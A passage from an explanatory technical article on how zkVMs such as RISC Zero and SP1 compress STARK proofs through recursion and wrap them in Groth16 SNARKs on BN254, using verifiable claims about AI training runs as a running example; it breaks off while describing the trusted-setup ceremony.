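# Wrapping STARK proofs in pairing-based SNARKs: how it works, what it weakens, and what it means for proofs about AI training

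## STARKs, pairing-based SNARKs and the reason for combining them

A succinct proof is a short string that lets a verifier check that a computation ran correctly without redoing it. Two families are widely used. STARKs rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes, and their proofs are typically tens or hundreds of kilobytes long. Pairing-based SNARKs rely on elliptic curves. Groth16, the common kind with the smallest proofs, produces proofs of a few hundred bytes.

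Zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an ordinary compiled program ran correctly, often use both kinds of proof. RISC Zero and SP1, two of the best known, first produce a STARK and can then produce a Groth16 proof that the STARK passed verification. This last step is the wrapper. The STARK is the inner proof, and the Groth16 proof that users publish in its place is the outer proof.

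The outer proof depends on the elliptic curve BN254, which privacy applications such as Tornado Cash also use. On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation said that the cryptography in those applications is vulnerable to today's computers (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*).

### A claim about a training run

Suppose an AI developer publishes a claim that running training program P on the committed data D produced the model with fingerprint H in at most T machine steps.

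A fingerprint here is the output of a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, usually 32 bytes. A good hash function is collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two files with the same output. A developer who publishes a data set's fingerprint before training has therefore committed to that data set and cannot swap in another afterwards.

The claim is the statement, the developer is the prover, and whoever checks the proof (a regulator, a customer, a program on a blockchain) is the verifier. The witness is the private material that makes the statement true, which consists of the data itself, the finished weights and every intermediate state of the run. *Scalable Zero Knowledge with no Trusted Setup* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues) uses one general form for statements about all computations, which is that a program, given a public input and a private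 witness, reaches a certain output within T cycles. For the training claim, the program is P, the public input is the fingerprint of D, and the output is H.

*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, the 2016 paper behind Groth16, lists the properties such a proof should have. Completeness means an honest prover with a valid witness can convince the verifier. Soundness means nobody can feasibly produce an accepted proof of a false statement. Zero knowledge means the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement, so the developer's data and weights stay private. Engineers measure soundness in security bits, where n bits means a forger needs about 2^n steps.

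This plain form of soundness is too weak for a claim about fingerprints. A 32-byte fingerprint fits a vast number of possible data sets, so one that matches the fingerprint and also yields H may well exist, even if nobody could ever find it. The statement would then be true whether or not the developer had such a data set. The training claim needs the stronger property that Groth calls knowledge soundness, which means that whenever a prover produces an accepted proof, an algorithm with full access to that prover's internal state could extract a witness. The developer must therefore have had the data. In everyday use, "soundness" often covers both properties.

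The compute limit applies only to the training run in the statement, so the proof would still be valid if the developer had spent any amount of computation on discarded runs. For large models, the whole example is also still only a goal. *Frontiers and Open Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook that covers work up to early 2026, describes proofs of training at the scale of GPT models as "far out of reach".

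### How a STARK works

*Scalable, transparent, and post-quantum secure computational integrity* (Ben-Sasson, Bentov and colleagues, 2018) introduced STARKs. The prover's basic tool is the Merkle tree, which commits to a long list with a single hash. The prover hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. To reveal an entry, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the root. For a list of a billion entries, the prover sends 30 hashes, which take up a little under a kilobyte.

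The proof starts from the execution trace, a table with one row for each step of the computation and one column for each register. Ben-Sasson and colleagues illustrate it with a toy sequence in which each number is the product of the two before it. The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders modulo a prime. Each row of the trace holds two consecutive numbers. If one row is (X₀, X₁) and the next is (Y₀, Y₁), then a correct trace satisfies

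Y₀ − X₁ = 0 and Y₁ − X₀·X₁ = 0

at every step, and its last entry equals the announced result. In a zkVM the columns hold the state of a simulated processor, and the rules encode its instruction set. The trace of a training run has the same shape, with enormously more rows.

Checking every row would mean redoing the work, so the prover turns each column into a polynomial. For a column of T entries, exactly one polynomial of degree below T passes through all of them. The prover evaluates it at many more points, say 8T, and commits to the values with a Merkle tree. The extra points make spot checks useful because two different polynomials of degree below T agree at fewer than T points, so changing a single entry of the trace changes more than seven eighths of that column's committed values.

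Next the verifier sends random numbers, which the prover uses to merge all the rules into one polynomial, Q. If every rule holds at every step, Q is zero at each point that stands for a step, so it is divisible by Z, the polynomial whose zeros are exactly those points. If even one step is wrong, Q is almost certainly not divisible by Z, and the values of Q/Z do not lie on any polynomial of low degree. The verifier can calculate any value of Q/Z from two rows of the extended trace, so the prover cannot substitute other values.

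Finally, the FRI protocol tests whether the committed lists come from low-degree polynomials. The prover repeatedly folds a list into a shorter one, using a fresh random number each time, and the verifier checks each list against the next at a few random positions. The verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of T.

With an eightfold extension, each opened position adds about three bits of security, so 120 bits take about 40 positions. This count relies on a conjecture about the best possible attack, as Ben-Sasson and colleagues state, and the bounds they could prove require up to three times as many positions. The proof includes a Merkle path for each opened position in each of several trees, and these paths account for most of a STARK's size.

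In the exchange so far, the verifier picks the random numbers after the prover has committed. To turn the exchange into a single string, the prover instead derives those numbers by hashing everything sent up to that point, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the prover also mixes randomness into the polynomials so that the few opened values reveal nothing. No step needs a secret parameter, so a STARK has no trusted setup.

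### Elliptic curves and pairings

The points of an elliptic curve form a group under a rule that combines any two points into a third. Adding a copies of a public point U gives the point aU, which a computer can calculate quickly by repeated doubling, even when a has 254 binary digits. Finding a from U and aU is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the curve's security depends on this being infeasible.

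A point such as aU therefore hides the number a while still allowing some arithmetic on it. Anyone can add aU and bU to get (a + b)U without knowing a or b. Multiplying two hidden numbers is harder, and for this cryptographers use a pairing, a map e that takes one point from each of two groups into a third group and satisfies

e(aU, bV) = e(U, V)^(ab).

With a pairing e, a verifier who sees only the points aU, bV and cU can check whether c equals a times b by testing whether e(aU, bV) equals e(cU, V). Since any computation can be expressed as additions and multiplications, a prover can encode an entire computation in a few such tests. Groth reduced the proof to three curve points and the check to one equation with three pairings, however long the computation. This scheme requires a trusted setup, a one-time procedure whose secret values somebody must destroy.

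Groth proved soundness only against attackers who use the group operations and the pairing as black boxes, a choice he calls "an aggressive stance". The proof does not cover attackers who exploit the particular structure of a curve such as BN254.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would threaten pairing-based SNARKs far more than STARKs. Let U be a public point and W = sU a second point, where s is the secret. The function f(x, y) = xU + yW equals (x + sy)U. Lowering x by s and raising y by 1 leaves the value of f unchanged, so f has a hidden period that contains the secret. Shor's algorithm finds such periods efficiently using the quantum Fourier transform. *Frontiers and Open Problems* traces the weakness of all discrete-logarithm systems to this kind of periodic structure. Using a larger curve would delay the attack only a little, because the work required grows slowly with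 the size of the numbers.

A hash function has no such known structure. The best quantum attack the chapter gives for it is Grover's algorithm, which searches N possibilities in about √N steps. It reduces a search of 2^128 steps on an ordinary computer to about 2^64. This seriously weakens the hash, but doubling the hash's length restores the original level of security.

The size figures in the table come from IPTF, an Ethereum task force that compares proof systems for privacy applications. A circuit is the computation written out as a fixed set of additions and multiplications.

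| | STARK | Groth16 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof size | about 50–200 kilobytes | about 200 bytes |
| Verification work | many hashes; grows with the logarithm of the run's length | three pairings, plus a little work for each public input |
| Setup | no secrets | trusted setup for each circuit |
| Assumptions | a collision-resistant hash function and the Fiat–Shamir heuristic | hard discrete logarithms, stronger assumptions about pairings, an honest setup |
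| Effect of a quantum computer | smaller margin; longer hashes restore it | forgery becomes feasible |

### Why people combine them

A developer could in principle prove the whole training run in Groth16 and get the tiny proof directly, but the setup makes this impractical for long programs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues timed the setup of libSNARK, an older pairing-based library, at about 16 seconds for a circuit of a million multiplications, and found that the time grows in proportion to the circuit's size. Their test program needed about 2,000 multiplications per machine cycle, so 16 seconds of setup covered about 500 cycles. At that rate, the setup for a program of a trillion cycles would take about a thousand years. Better hardware and software shorten this, but the time still grows in proportion to the circuit's size, and each new circuit needs a new setup.

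The sources seem to disagree on proving time. Ben-Sasson and colleagues found their STARK prover at least ten times as fast as libSNARK on the same 32-core server. IPTF rates the work of proving as low for Groth16 and high for STARKs. Most of the difference comes from the workloads. IPTF has typical privacy applications in mind, where the circuits are small, while the STARK measurements used long sequential programs. Ben-Sasson and colleagues acknowledge that other systems do better on small circuits, or on a fixed circuit that a prover uses many times.

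Checking a STARK is that kind of job. The checking procedure is short, and it is the same for every program once the system has converted its STARKs to a standard form. LambdaClass' *Proof aggregation techniques* gives this as the advantage of using two provers. The first handles arbitrary programs quickly, and the second needs only one optimised circuit, for STARK verification. One trusted setup therefore serves every program.

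The pressure for smaller proofs came from blockchains, since an ordinary laptop can download a 200-kilobyte STARK in a moment. Ethereum charges for data and computation in a unit called gas, and the contract that checks a proof has to receive all of it. According to *Worst-Case Block Size and Calldata Repricing for Glamsterdam*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the network's Pectra upgrade raised the price for data-heavy transactions to 40 gas per non-zero byte. A transaction that carries a 200-kilobyte STARK therefore costs at least about 8 million gas. SP1's Groth16 proof is about 260 bytes long and costs about 270,000 gas to verify, roughly a thirtieth as much, according to *Proof Types*, a page by Succinct, the company that develops SP1.

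Both companies gave this reason when they introduced their wrappers. Succinct's *Onchain Verification*, an older page of the SP1 documentation, calls STARK verification on Ethereum "very expensive" and offers wrapping as the solution. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Proof*, Gafni announced RISC Zero's first proof on an Ethereum test network. He put the cost of posting and checking it at under 15 dollars at the time's prices, whether the proof covered one digital signature or a million. The wrapper had cut the proof from hundreds of kilobytes to hundreds of bytes.

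Some blockchains can check a STARK directly. Yano (2026), in *solana-pqzk-fullchain*, built a verifier that runs entirely on Solana, a competitor of Ethereum. This took a good deal of engineering, with the software uploading the data in chunks, hashing through a built-in system function and rearranging the code to fit Solana's memory limits. The proof it checks covers only a simple counter tied to the hash of an encrypted message, so the work shows that direct verification is possible on such a chain, but not what it would cost for a zkVM proof.

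Users of either zkVM can leave out the wrapper if they do not need to verify proofs on a blockchain. For those who still care about proof size, Succinct recommends SP1's "compressed" proof, a STARK of constant size. RISC Zero's *Proof System Overview* describes an equivalent, the "succinct receipt", which is a single STARK for the entire run and also the input to the Groth16 step.

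## From a program run to a single STARK proof

The Groth16 wrapper takes in one STARK of fixed size, which a zkVM produces in several stages. RISC Zero and SP1 both cut the run into pieces, prove each piece, merge the proofs into one, and then redo that proof with a different hash function. The stages below are those of RISC Zero 3.0 and SP1 6. SP1's current release, 6.10.0, still uses the circuits of version 6.1.0, according to Succinct's *Upgrade Guides*.

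### Splitting the run

A prover could in principle make one STARK for a whole run, but it would have to hold the extended trace in memory. On an Apple M1 laptop, RISC Zero (2023) measured memory use of 234 megabytes for a run of 32,000 cycles, 7.5 gigabytes for about a million and 15 gigabytes for about two million. At that rate, a billion cycles would need around 7 terabytes. The proof grew only from 201 to 298 kilobytes over the same range.

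The Ethereum Foundation's *Towards a zkVM architecture whitepaper* (2026) considers zkVM runs of a billion instructions and explains that they are split into pieces because proving them whole is slow. RISC Zero calls the pieces segments, and SP1 calls them shards. RISC Zero's code supports segments of up to 2^24 cycles, about 17 million. An SP1 shard has a size of roughly 2^22, or 4 million, according to L2BEAT, a site that analyses blockchain scaling systems. With splitting, the memory a prover needs depends on the length of a piece rather than the whole run, and many machines can prove different pieces at the same time.

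The STARK for each piece works like the toy example in the previous section, but it must also check memory reads. The rules in that example compared only neighbouring rows of the trace, while a real program may read a value it wrote a million steps earlier. RISC Zero's *Proof System Sequence Diagram and Spec*, an early description of the system, gives one solution. The prover commits to the data twice, once in the order of execution and once sorted by storage location and then by time. In the sorted copy, each read comes directly after the previous access to the same location, so a rule about neighbouring rows can check that the read returned the right value. Extra columns prove that the two copies contain the same entries.

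Valid proofs of the individual shards prove a valid run only if the shards also fit together. The verifier code in Succinct's *sp1-prover 6.1.0* lists the conditions. The first shard must start at the program's first instruction. Each later shard must start at the instruction and time where the previous one stopped, and the last must end with the program halted. Memory must be checked across all shards, because one shard may read what another wrote. Each shard's proof includes a running total of these accesses, and the totals of all shards must sum to zero. The code also tracks the program's exit code. A prover can prove the correct execution of a program that crashes, but SP1 6.10.0 rejects such proofs by default.

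At this point the prover has a list of STARKs, which RISC Zero calls a composite receipt and SP1 calls a core proof. A verifier could check the list directly, but its size grows in proportion to the length of the run. At 2023 proof sizes, a run of a billion cycles split into segments of a million would produce about 270 megabytes, and a run of a trillion cycles would produce about 270 gigabytes.

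### Why recursion keeps the proof small

Recursion replaces this list with a single proof. A STARK verifier is a short program that recomputes some hashes, does some arithmetic on the opened values, and accepts or rejects. The prover runs this program on a finished proof, records the run as a trace, and makes a new STARK for that trace. The new proof shows that the prover had an earlier proof that the verifier accepts. The earlier proof is now part of the witness, and nobody else needs to see it.

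This argument relies on knowledge soundness, the stronger property from the previous section. Even for a false statement, there are usually some strings that a verifier would accept, although nobody can feasibly find one. A proof that such a string exists would therefore not show that the statement is true. With knowledge soundness, an extractor can recover the old proof from the prover of the new one, and then the original witness from the prover of the old one.

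A merged proof stays the same size however many segments it covers, because a STARK's size depends on the length of the computation it proves. Merging two proofs means running the verifier twice, which takes the same number of steps whether the proofs cover two segments or two thousand. Merged proofs all have the same format and size, so the prover can merge them again.

A training run of a trillion cycles, split into segments of 2^20 cycles, has just under a million segments. Merging their proofs in pairs takes one fewer merge than there are segments. The merges happen in 20 rounds, and machines can do all the merges in a round in parallel. The final proof is the same size as it would be for two segments. The total proving work still grows in proportion to the length of the run, and recursion adds to it.

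Each merge must also combine the two statements correctly, or the final proof could be valid but not cover the whole run. In January 2026, the Ethereum Foundation asked zkVM developers to document what each recursion step proves and how these statements add up to a claim about the full program, with the accompanying security argument due by December 2026.

### The stages in RISC Zero

RISC Zero's *Recursive Proving* describes two STARK circuits, one for programs and one for recursion. The first simulates a processor with the RISC-V instruction set, an open standard that ordinary compilers can target. A STARK verifier could run on this simulated processor, but slowly. The recursion circuit has fewer columns and an instruction set suited to cryptography. It runs several small programs, four of which matter here.

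The lift program takes the STARK of one segment and produces a new STARK from the recursion circuit. RISC Zero calls this new proof a succinct receipt. Segments can differ in length, and RISC Zero's *succinct.rs* (2025), a source file, lists a separate version of lift for each permitted power-of-two length. The new proof takes the same time to check whatever the length of the segment.

Next, join takes two succinct receipts for neighbouring stretches of the run and produces one for the combined stretch. The prover repeats this until a single receipt covers the whole run.

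Some runs also need resolve, which removes an assumption from a receipt. Suppose a developer proves in one run that a program cleaned the data set D, and in a second run that training on the cleaned data produced the model. The second receipt can include the first result as an assumption, in which case it is valid only if somebody also proves the cleaning. The resolve program verifies both receipts and produces one without the assumption.

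A STARK from the recursion circuit shows only that some recursion program ran correctly. The circuit can run any program written for it, so a forger could write one that reports success without verifying anything. To prevent this, each receipt includes an identifier of the program that produced it and a Merkle path showing that the program is on a fixed list. The verifier holds the root of the list and also checks that the recursion program applied the same list to its input proofs, so the restriction extends down to the segments.

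After the last join or resolve, the prover has one succinct receipt of about 200 kilobytes for the entire run. To prepare it for wrapping, a fourth program, identity_p254, verifies the receipt and produces another STARK with the same claim. The only difference is that the prover builds the new proof's Merkle trees and derives its random numbers with the hash function Poseidon254, which suits the Groth16 circuit that comes next.

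### The stages in SP1

SP1 has a stage for each of these jobs and one more. The names come from Succinct's *Recursion* and from the source code.

| Job | RISC Zero | SP1 | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove each piece of the run | RISC-V circuit | core | one STARK per piece |
| Bring the proofs into one format | lift | normalize | one uniform STARK per piece |
| Merge them | join, two at a time | compress, usually three or four at a time | one STARK for the run |
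| Fix the format completely | no separate stage | shrink | one STARK with a single fixed key |
| Change the hash | identity_p254 | wrap | one STARK with hashes in the BN254 field |

SP1 needs the normalize stage because its shards differ in which tables they contain, as well as in length. SP1 groups similar instructions into tables, and a shard includes only the tables it needs. A shard full of multiplications has different tables from one that mostly moves data, so its proof has to be checked by a different procedure. After the normalize stage, the same procedure can check every proof. SP1 then merges four proofs at a time, which takes five rounds for a thousand shards instead of the ten needed when merging in pairs.

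To verify a compressed proof, SP1 checks that the recursion program's key is on a list of permitted keys. A key is a short description of a program, and the verifier needs it to check that program's proofs. SP1 also checks a marker showing that the merging is complete. Without this check, a developer could present the proof for one branch of the tree, say the last tenth of a training run, as a proof of the whole run.

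The shrink program verifies a single proof instead of several, as the comments in Succinct's *recursion.rs* describe. The verifier code suggests that this step is useful because it gives the wrap program only one kind of input. A compressed proof can have any key on the permitted list, depending on how the tree ended, while a shrink proof always has the same key. Despite its name, the wrap program produces another hash-based proof, and the pairing-based wrapper comes after it.

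The proofs in SP1 6 also use different mathematics from the STARKs of the previous section. According to Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Is Now Live on Mainnet*, this is the first zkVM to rely entirely on multilinear polynomials. In the earlier construction, a column of the trace became a high-degree polynomial in one variable. Here, a column of 2^k entries becomes a polynomial in k variables, with degree at most one in each. The entries are the polynomial's values at the 2^k points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. According to L2BEAT, the advantage is less use of the fast Fourier transform, whose running time grows somewhat faster than the length of the column. The prover still commits to its data with Merkle trees and must still pass a low-degree test, and L2BEAT classes the system as a STARK.

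### Why the last STARK uses a different hash

Both systems do their STARK arithmetic modulo a prime just under 2^31. RISC Zero uses BabyBear, 2^31 − 2^27 + 1, and SP1 uses KoalaBear, 2^31 − 2^24 + 1 (NVIDIA's *Prime Field Constants* lists both). These numbers fit in 32 bits and their products in 64, so processors and graphics cards can multiply them quickly. Two billion values would be too few for the verifier's random numbers, so the systems draw those from a larger field, where each element consists of four of the smaller numbers.

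Groth16 on the curve BN254 fixes this choice. It represents a number a as the curve point aU. Adding U to any point on the curve p times, where p is a particular 254-bit prime, returns the original point, so all arithmetic in the circuit is modulo p. *Crate p3_bn254*, the documentation of a software library, gives all 77 digits of p.

Checking 31-bit arithmetic in such a circuit is awkward. Let q be the small prime, and suppose the circuit has to check that c is the remainder of a·b modulo q. The prover supplies the quotient k, and the circuit checks that

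a·b = k·q + c.

But the circuit only checks this equation modulo p, where a prover who can choose a huge k can satisfy it for any c. The circuit must therefore also check that k and c are both below 2^31. The simplest way is to split each into 31 binary digits and test that every digit d satisfies d·(d − 1) = 0, which takes one multiplication per digit. One multiplication in the small field then requires more than 60 in the large one. Engineers can avoid much of this overhead by adding up many products before taking a remainder, since a 254-bit number can hold the sum of many 62-bit products, but some overhead remains.

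Hashing is most of what a STARK verifier does, and it takes even more multiplications. A conventional hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles individual bits over 64 rounds. A circuit needs roughly one multiplication for each bit operation, or tens of thousands per hash. Cryptographers designed the Poseidon hash functions for proof systems, using only additions and multiplications in a prime field. A Poseidon hash takes a few hundred multiplications if that field is the circuit's own, but more if it is a 31-bit field, as in the earlier stages of both zkVMs, because the circuit must again handle remainders.

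For example, if a STARK opens 40 positions in each of three Merkle trees, all 20 levels high, its verifier computes 2,400 hashes for the Merkle paths alone. The Groth16 circuit would need about 60 million multiplications for these paths with a hash that takes 25,000 multiplications, but about 600,000 with one that takes 250.

For this reason, the last STARK uses a version of Poseidon that works modulo p. Its execution trace stays in the 31-bit field, so the Groth16 circuit still has to do some awkward 31-bit arithmetic, but hashing no longer dominates. Some of the work moves to the STARK prover, which must now hash its Merkle trees with 254-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit processor, multiplying two 254-bit numbers takes 16 word multiplications, plus the work of reducing the result modulo p. Using this hash for every segment's proof would slow down the whole pipeline, but using it only for the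 last STARK adds a fixed amount of work, because that STARK proves a statement about one proof of fixed size.

SP1 changes the hash in the wrap stage, although Succinct's documentation places the change in the shrink stage. In the code of version 6.1.0, shrink uses the same hash settings as compress, and only wrap uses the settings for BN254. Succinct's *Crate sp1_primitives* divides the stages in the same way.

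### Timings from one laptop

*merkle-wrapping-with-risc0* (2024), a small test by the blockchain software company Cardinal Cryptography, reports how long each stage of RISC Zero's pipeline took on a laptop with an Intel Core i7-12800H processor and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| STARK proving | 13.9 s |
| Compression to a succinct receipt | 12.2 s |
| Conversion to the Poseidon hash for BN254 | 41.2 s |
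| Groth16 wrapping | 25.9 s |

The whole pipeline took about 93 seconds, and nearly three quarters of that went into the last two steps, which only a blockchain user needs. The change of hash was by far the slowest step. It took more than three times as long as the compression, although both steps mainly prove that a STARK passed verification. The difference comes from 254-bit hashing, which is slow on an ordinary processor. Succinct reports a similar time for SP1, about a minute and a half on top of the compressed proof, but doesn't name the hardware. Its wrapper uses PLONK, another pairing-based SNARK.

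The last two steps would take a much smaller share of the time for a long program. The composite receipt in Cardinal Cryptography's test was 232 kilobytes, about the size of one STARK, so the program almost certainly fitted into a single segment and the prover had nothing to join. If a run had a thousand segments, and each lift and each join took about as long as the compression did here, the same laptop would need more than ten hours to reach the succinct receipt. The last two steps would still take 67 seconds, less than 0.2 per cent of the total, so wrapping would add very little to the time needed for a proof about a large training run.

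The absolute times are a weaker guide. They date from April 2024, before RISC Zero 3.0, and come from single runs. When Cardinal Cryptography timed the STARK steps separately, without the wrapper, the first step took 12.5 seconds instead of 13.9, so differences of ten per cent mean little. Serious provers also use graphics cards. Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs* reports that a cluster of 16 Nvidia RTX 5090 cards proved 99.7 per cent of a sample of 954 Ethereum blocks in under 12 seconds each, less time than the laptop spent on its one small program. That result is for a different zkVM, and it does not show how much faster the change of hash would run on such hardware than on the laptop.

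The laptop verified the succinct receipt in about 12 milliseconds and the Groth16 proof in about 5, a difference that a regulator checking proofs on an ordinary computer would not notice. The proof's size fell far more, from 217 kilobytes to 256 bytes.

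## The Groth16 step: turning a 200-kilobyte proof into a few hundred bytes

After the change of hash, the prover holds one STARK of about 200 kilobytes in a format that never varies. The wrapper doesn't shrink those bytes in the way a compression program shrinks a file. The prover keeps the STARK private and publishes a Groth16 proof of a new statement:

"I know a STARK that the fixed STARK verifier accepts for this program and this output."

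The STARK is now the witness, and only the program's fingerprint and the output are public. For the training claim, the output would contain the fingerprints of the data and the model, and the limit on machine steps. The STARK's length affects only the prover's work, not the size of the Groth16 proof.

### The STARK verifier as a circuit

Groth16 can prove only one kind of statement, which is that somebody knows numbers satisfying a fixed list of equations modulo the prime p. In Groth's formulation the numbers are a₁, a₂, … , aₘ, together with the constant a₀ = 1, and every equation has the form

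(weighted sum of the a's) × (weighted sum of the a's) = (weighted sum of the a's).

The first few numbers are the public inputs and the rest are the witness. Additions fit inside the sums without requiring extra multiplications, so engineers measure a circuit's size by its number of multiplications.

A circuit has no loops and no branches. Where the verifier program runs the same code for each of 40 opened positions, the circuit contains 40 copies of it. Decisions need a little algebra. When the verifier climbs a Merkle path, for instance, it hashes the current value h together with its neighbour s, and their order depends on whether h is on the left or the right. The circuit represents the side by a number b, with the equation b·(b − 1) = 0 to force b to be 0 or 1, and then calculates

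left = h + b·(s − h), right = h + s − left.

One multiplication puts the two values in the correct order in either case. The circuit then hashes them with Poseidon. The main operation of Poseidon in this field is raising a number to the fifth power, which takes three multiplications. At the top of the path, another equation requires the result to equal the root in the STARK. The rest of the circuit recomputes the Fiat–Shamir random numbers, checks the FRI folding and tests the rules of the last execution trace. If the STARK fails any of these checks, no choice of numbers satisfies all the equations.

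RISC Zero wrote its verifier circuit in Circom, a language for such equations, according to the contract source on Etherscan. SP1 uses gnark, a software library. Each circuit can verify only one STARK format. A STARK with one more level in its Merkle trees would need more equations and therefore a different circuit, which is why the earlier stages fix the format.

### From equations to one polynomial identity

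A tiny circuit shows the next step. Suppose a prover wants to show knowledge of a number whose fifth power is 32. The public input is a₁ = 32, the secret number is a₂, and its square and fourth power are a₃ and a₄. The equations are

a₂·a₂ = a₃, a₃·a₃ = a₄, a₄·a₂ = a₁.

An honest prover uses a₂ = 2, a₃ = 4 and a₄ = 16. The scheme assigns each equation a point, here X = 1, 2 and 3, and collects the values of the left factors, right factors and products.

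| | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left factor, u | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Right factor, v | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Product, w | 4 | 16 | 32 |

Exactly one polynomial of degree below three passes through each row:

u(X) = 5X² − 13X + 10, v(X) = −2X² + 8X − 4, w(X) = 2X² + 6X − 4.

All three equations hold, so u·v − w is zero at 1, 2 and 3. It is therefore divisible by t(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)(X − 3), and long division gives

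u(X)·v(X) − w(X) = (6 − 10X)·t(X).

A prover who claimed 33 as the fifth power of 2 would have w(3) = 33. The left side would then be −1 at X = 3, and no quotient polynomial would exist. In general, a circuit with n equations yields polynomials of degree below n, and the prover has to find the quotient h in

u·v = w + h·t.

The STARK used the same technique when it divided Q by Z, but its verifier sends fresh random numbers and checks values at many positions. In Groth16, the setup chooses one secret point x, and every proof for that circuit shows that the identity holds at x. If the identity is false, its two sides agree at fewer than 2n points. With a million equations and about 2^254 possible values of x, the chance that x is one of those points is roughly 2^−233 for a prover who doesn't know x.

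The circuit fixes a polynomial uᵢ for each variable aᵢ, recording where that variable appears among the left factors. In the example, a₂ appears there only in the first equation, so u₂ has the values 1, 0 and 0. The full polynomial u is the sum of all the aᵢ·uᵢ, and v and w work the same way. The circuit determines the uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ in advance, as the trusted setup requires, and the prover contributes only the weights aᵢ.

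### Three points and one equation

Let G and H be fixed points in the two groups that the pairing takes as inputs. The setup publishes xG, x²G, x³G and so on. The prover can use these to calculate u(x)G without knowing x. In the example, u(x)G is 5(x²G) − 13(xG) + 10G.

Sending u(x)G, v(x)H and w(x)G as they are would prove little, because a cheating prover could use different values of the a's in each. Groth's solution brings in four more secret numbers, α, β, γ and δ. Leaving out some randomness for the moment, the first two points of the proof are

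A = (α + u(x))G and B = (β + v(x))H.

Multiplying the hidden numbers, and replacing u·v by w + h·t, gives

(α + u)(β + v) = αβ + (βu + αv + w) + h·t,

with every polynomial evaluated at x. The bracket in the middle is a sum with one term for each variable, aᵢ·(βuᵢ + αvᵢ + wᵢ). The verifier can handle the terms for the public inputs. The prover adds up the terms for the witness, includes h·t, divides by δ and sends the result as the third point, C. The verifier then accepts if

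e(A, B) = e(αG, βH) · e(L, γH) · e(C, δH).

Cryptographers often shorten this to e(A, B) = e(α, β)·e(L, γ)·e(C, δ), where the Greek letters stand for the corresponding points.

| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | the proof | prover |
| αG, βH, γH, δH | fixed points that hide the setup's secrets | setup |
| Kᵢ | the point ((βuᵢ(x) + αvᵢ(x) + wᵢ(x))/γ)G, one for each public input and one for the constant a₀ | setup |
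| L | K₀ + a₁K₁ + a₂K₂ + …, taken over the public inputs | verifier |
| e | the pairing | the curve |

The secrets α and β force the prover to use the same values throughout. Multiplying them by the prover's polynomials gives the terms βu and αv. The prover can balance these terms only with points from the setup, which already combine each uᵢ with the matching vᵢ and wᵢ. Dividing by γ and δ stops the prover from moving terms between the public and private parts.

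In the real proof, the prover also picks two new random numbers, r and s, each time. The prover adds rδG to A and sδH to B, and adjusts C so that the extra terms cancel. A and B then look like random points and reveal nothing about the witness. Succinct's *Security Model* acknowledges that SP1's individual STARK proofs are not currently zero-knowledge, while its Groth16 and PLONK proofs are. A developer who publishes an SP1 compressed proof instead of a wrapped one therefore has no guarantee that it keeps the training data private.

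On Ethereum, A and C each have two 32-byte coordinates. B lies in a group whose coordinates are twice as long, so the whole proof takes 64 + 128 + 64 = 256 bytes. RISC Zero's verifier contract, published on LineaScan, reads the proof as eight 32-byte numbers. This approach leaves little room for a smaller proof. Groth proved that a pairing-based proof cannot consist of a single group element if the prover and verifier use only the standard group operations, but left open whether two elements are enough.

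The prover does much more work. By Groth's count, proving a circuit with a million equations and a million variables takes about four million point multiplications in the first group and one million in the second, plus the work of finding h. Succinct's older documentation listed 32 gigabytes as the minimum memory for this step.

### What the public inputs contain

Each public input costs the verifier one point multiplication, so both systems hash long values before passing them to the circuit. SP1 6 has five public inputs, according to the code of *sp1-verifier 6.2.1*:

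- a hash of the program's key, which identifies the program
- a hash of the program's output
- the exit code
- the root of the list of permitted recursion programs
- a nonce, a number that a prover can use to tell one proof from another.

RISC Zero hashes the program's fingerprint, the output and the exit status into one digest, called the claim. The Groth16 step takes the claim as input, along with the root of RISC Zero's list of recursion programs and the identifier of the program that produced the last STARK.

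A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits, slightly too many to fit in a number below the 254-bit prime p. RISC Zero's contract splits each of its two digests into 128-bit halves, which make up four of its five public inputs. The copy of SP1's contract on Rust Digger keeps only the last 253 bits of the output hash. Dropping three bits reduces the work of finding two outputs with the same hash from about 2^128 steps to about 2^126.5, which makes no practical difference.

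This arrangement lets one contract check proofs for every program. *Native proof verification*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the usual design, in which each zkVM developer supplies a universal verifier contract and users pass in the program's identity and output along with the proof. RISC Zero's *Verifier Contracts* gives the example of a contract that stores only even numbers. When somebody submits a number, the contract hashes it and calls the verifier with that hash, the proof and the fingerprint of a program that tests for evenness. A proof made for another number fails because the different hash changes L, so the two sides of the equation no longer match.

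A regulator checking the training claim would do the same with the fingerprint of the agreed training program. Without this check, a developer could send a valid proof about a program that just prints the desired output.

The verifier must also check that the root of the list of recursion programs is correct. Code4rena (2025), a company that runs audit competitions, published a finding that two of SP1's verification functions read this root without comparing it to the correct one. The verifier must also check that A, B and C lie on the right curves and that each public input is less than p. *Audit of Risc0 Solana Programs*, by the security company zkSecurity, lists omitting either check as a common mistake in Groth16 verifiers. Adding p to an input leaves L unchanged, so without the second check the same proof would pass with two different public inputs.

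### The trusted setup

The points in the verification equation come from five secret numbers, α, β, γ, δ and x. Whoever runs the setup chooses them at random, publishes the points and must then destroy the numbers, because anyone who knows them can forge proofs.

For a circuit with a million equations and a million variables, the setup publishes about three million points in the first group, at 64 bytes each, and one million in the second, at 128 bytes each. Together they take up 320 megabytes, but only the prover needs most of them. An Ethereum contract that verifies proofs with five public inputs has to hold ten points, or 832 bytes.

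A ceremony usually has two phases. The first produces points that depend only on x, α and β, such as xⁱG, αxⁱG and βxⁱG for every i up to some limit. These work for any circuit below that size. Since the polynomials uᵢ, vᵢ and wᵢ are public, anyone can combine the points to calculate

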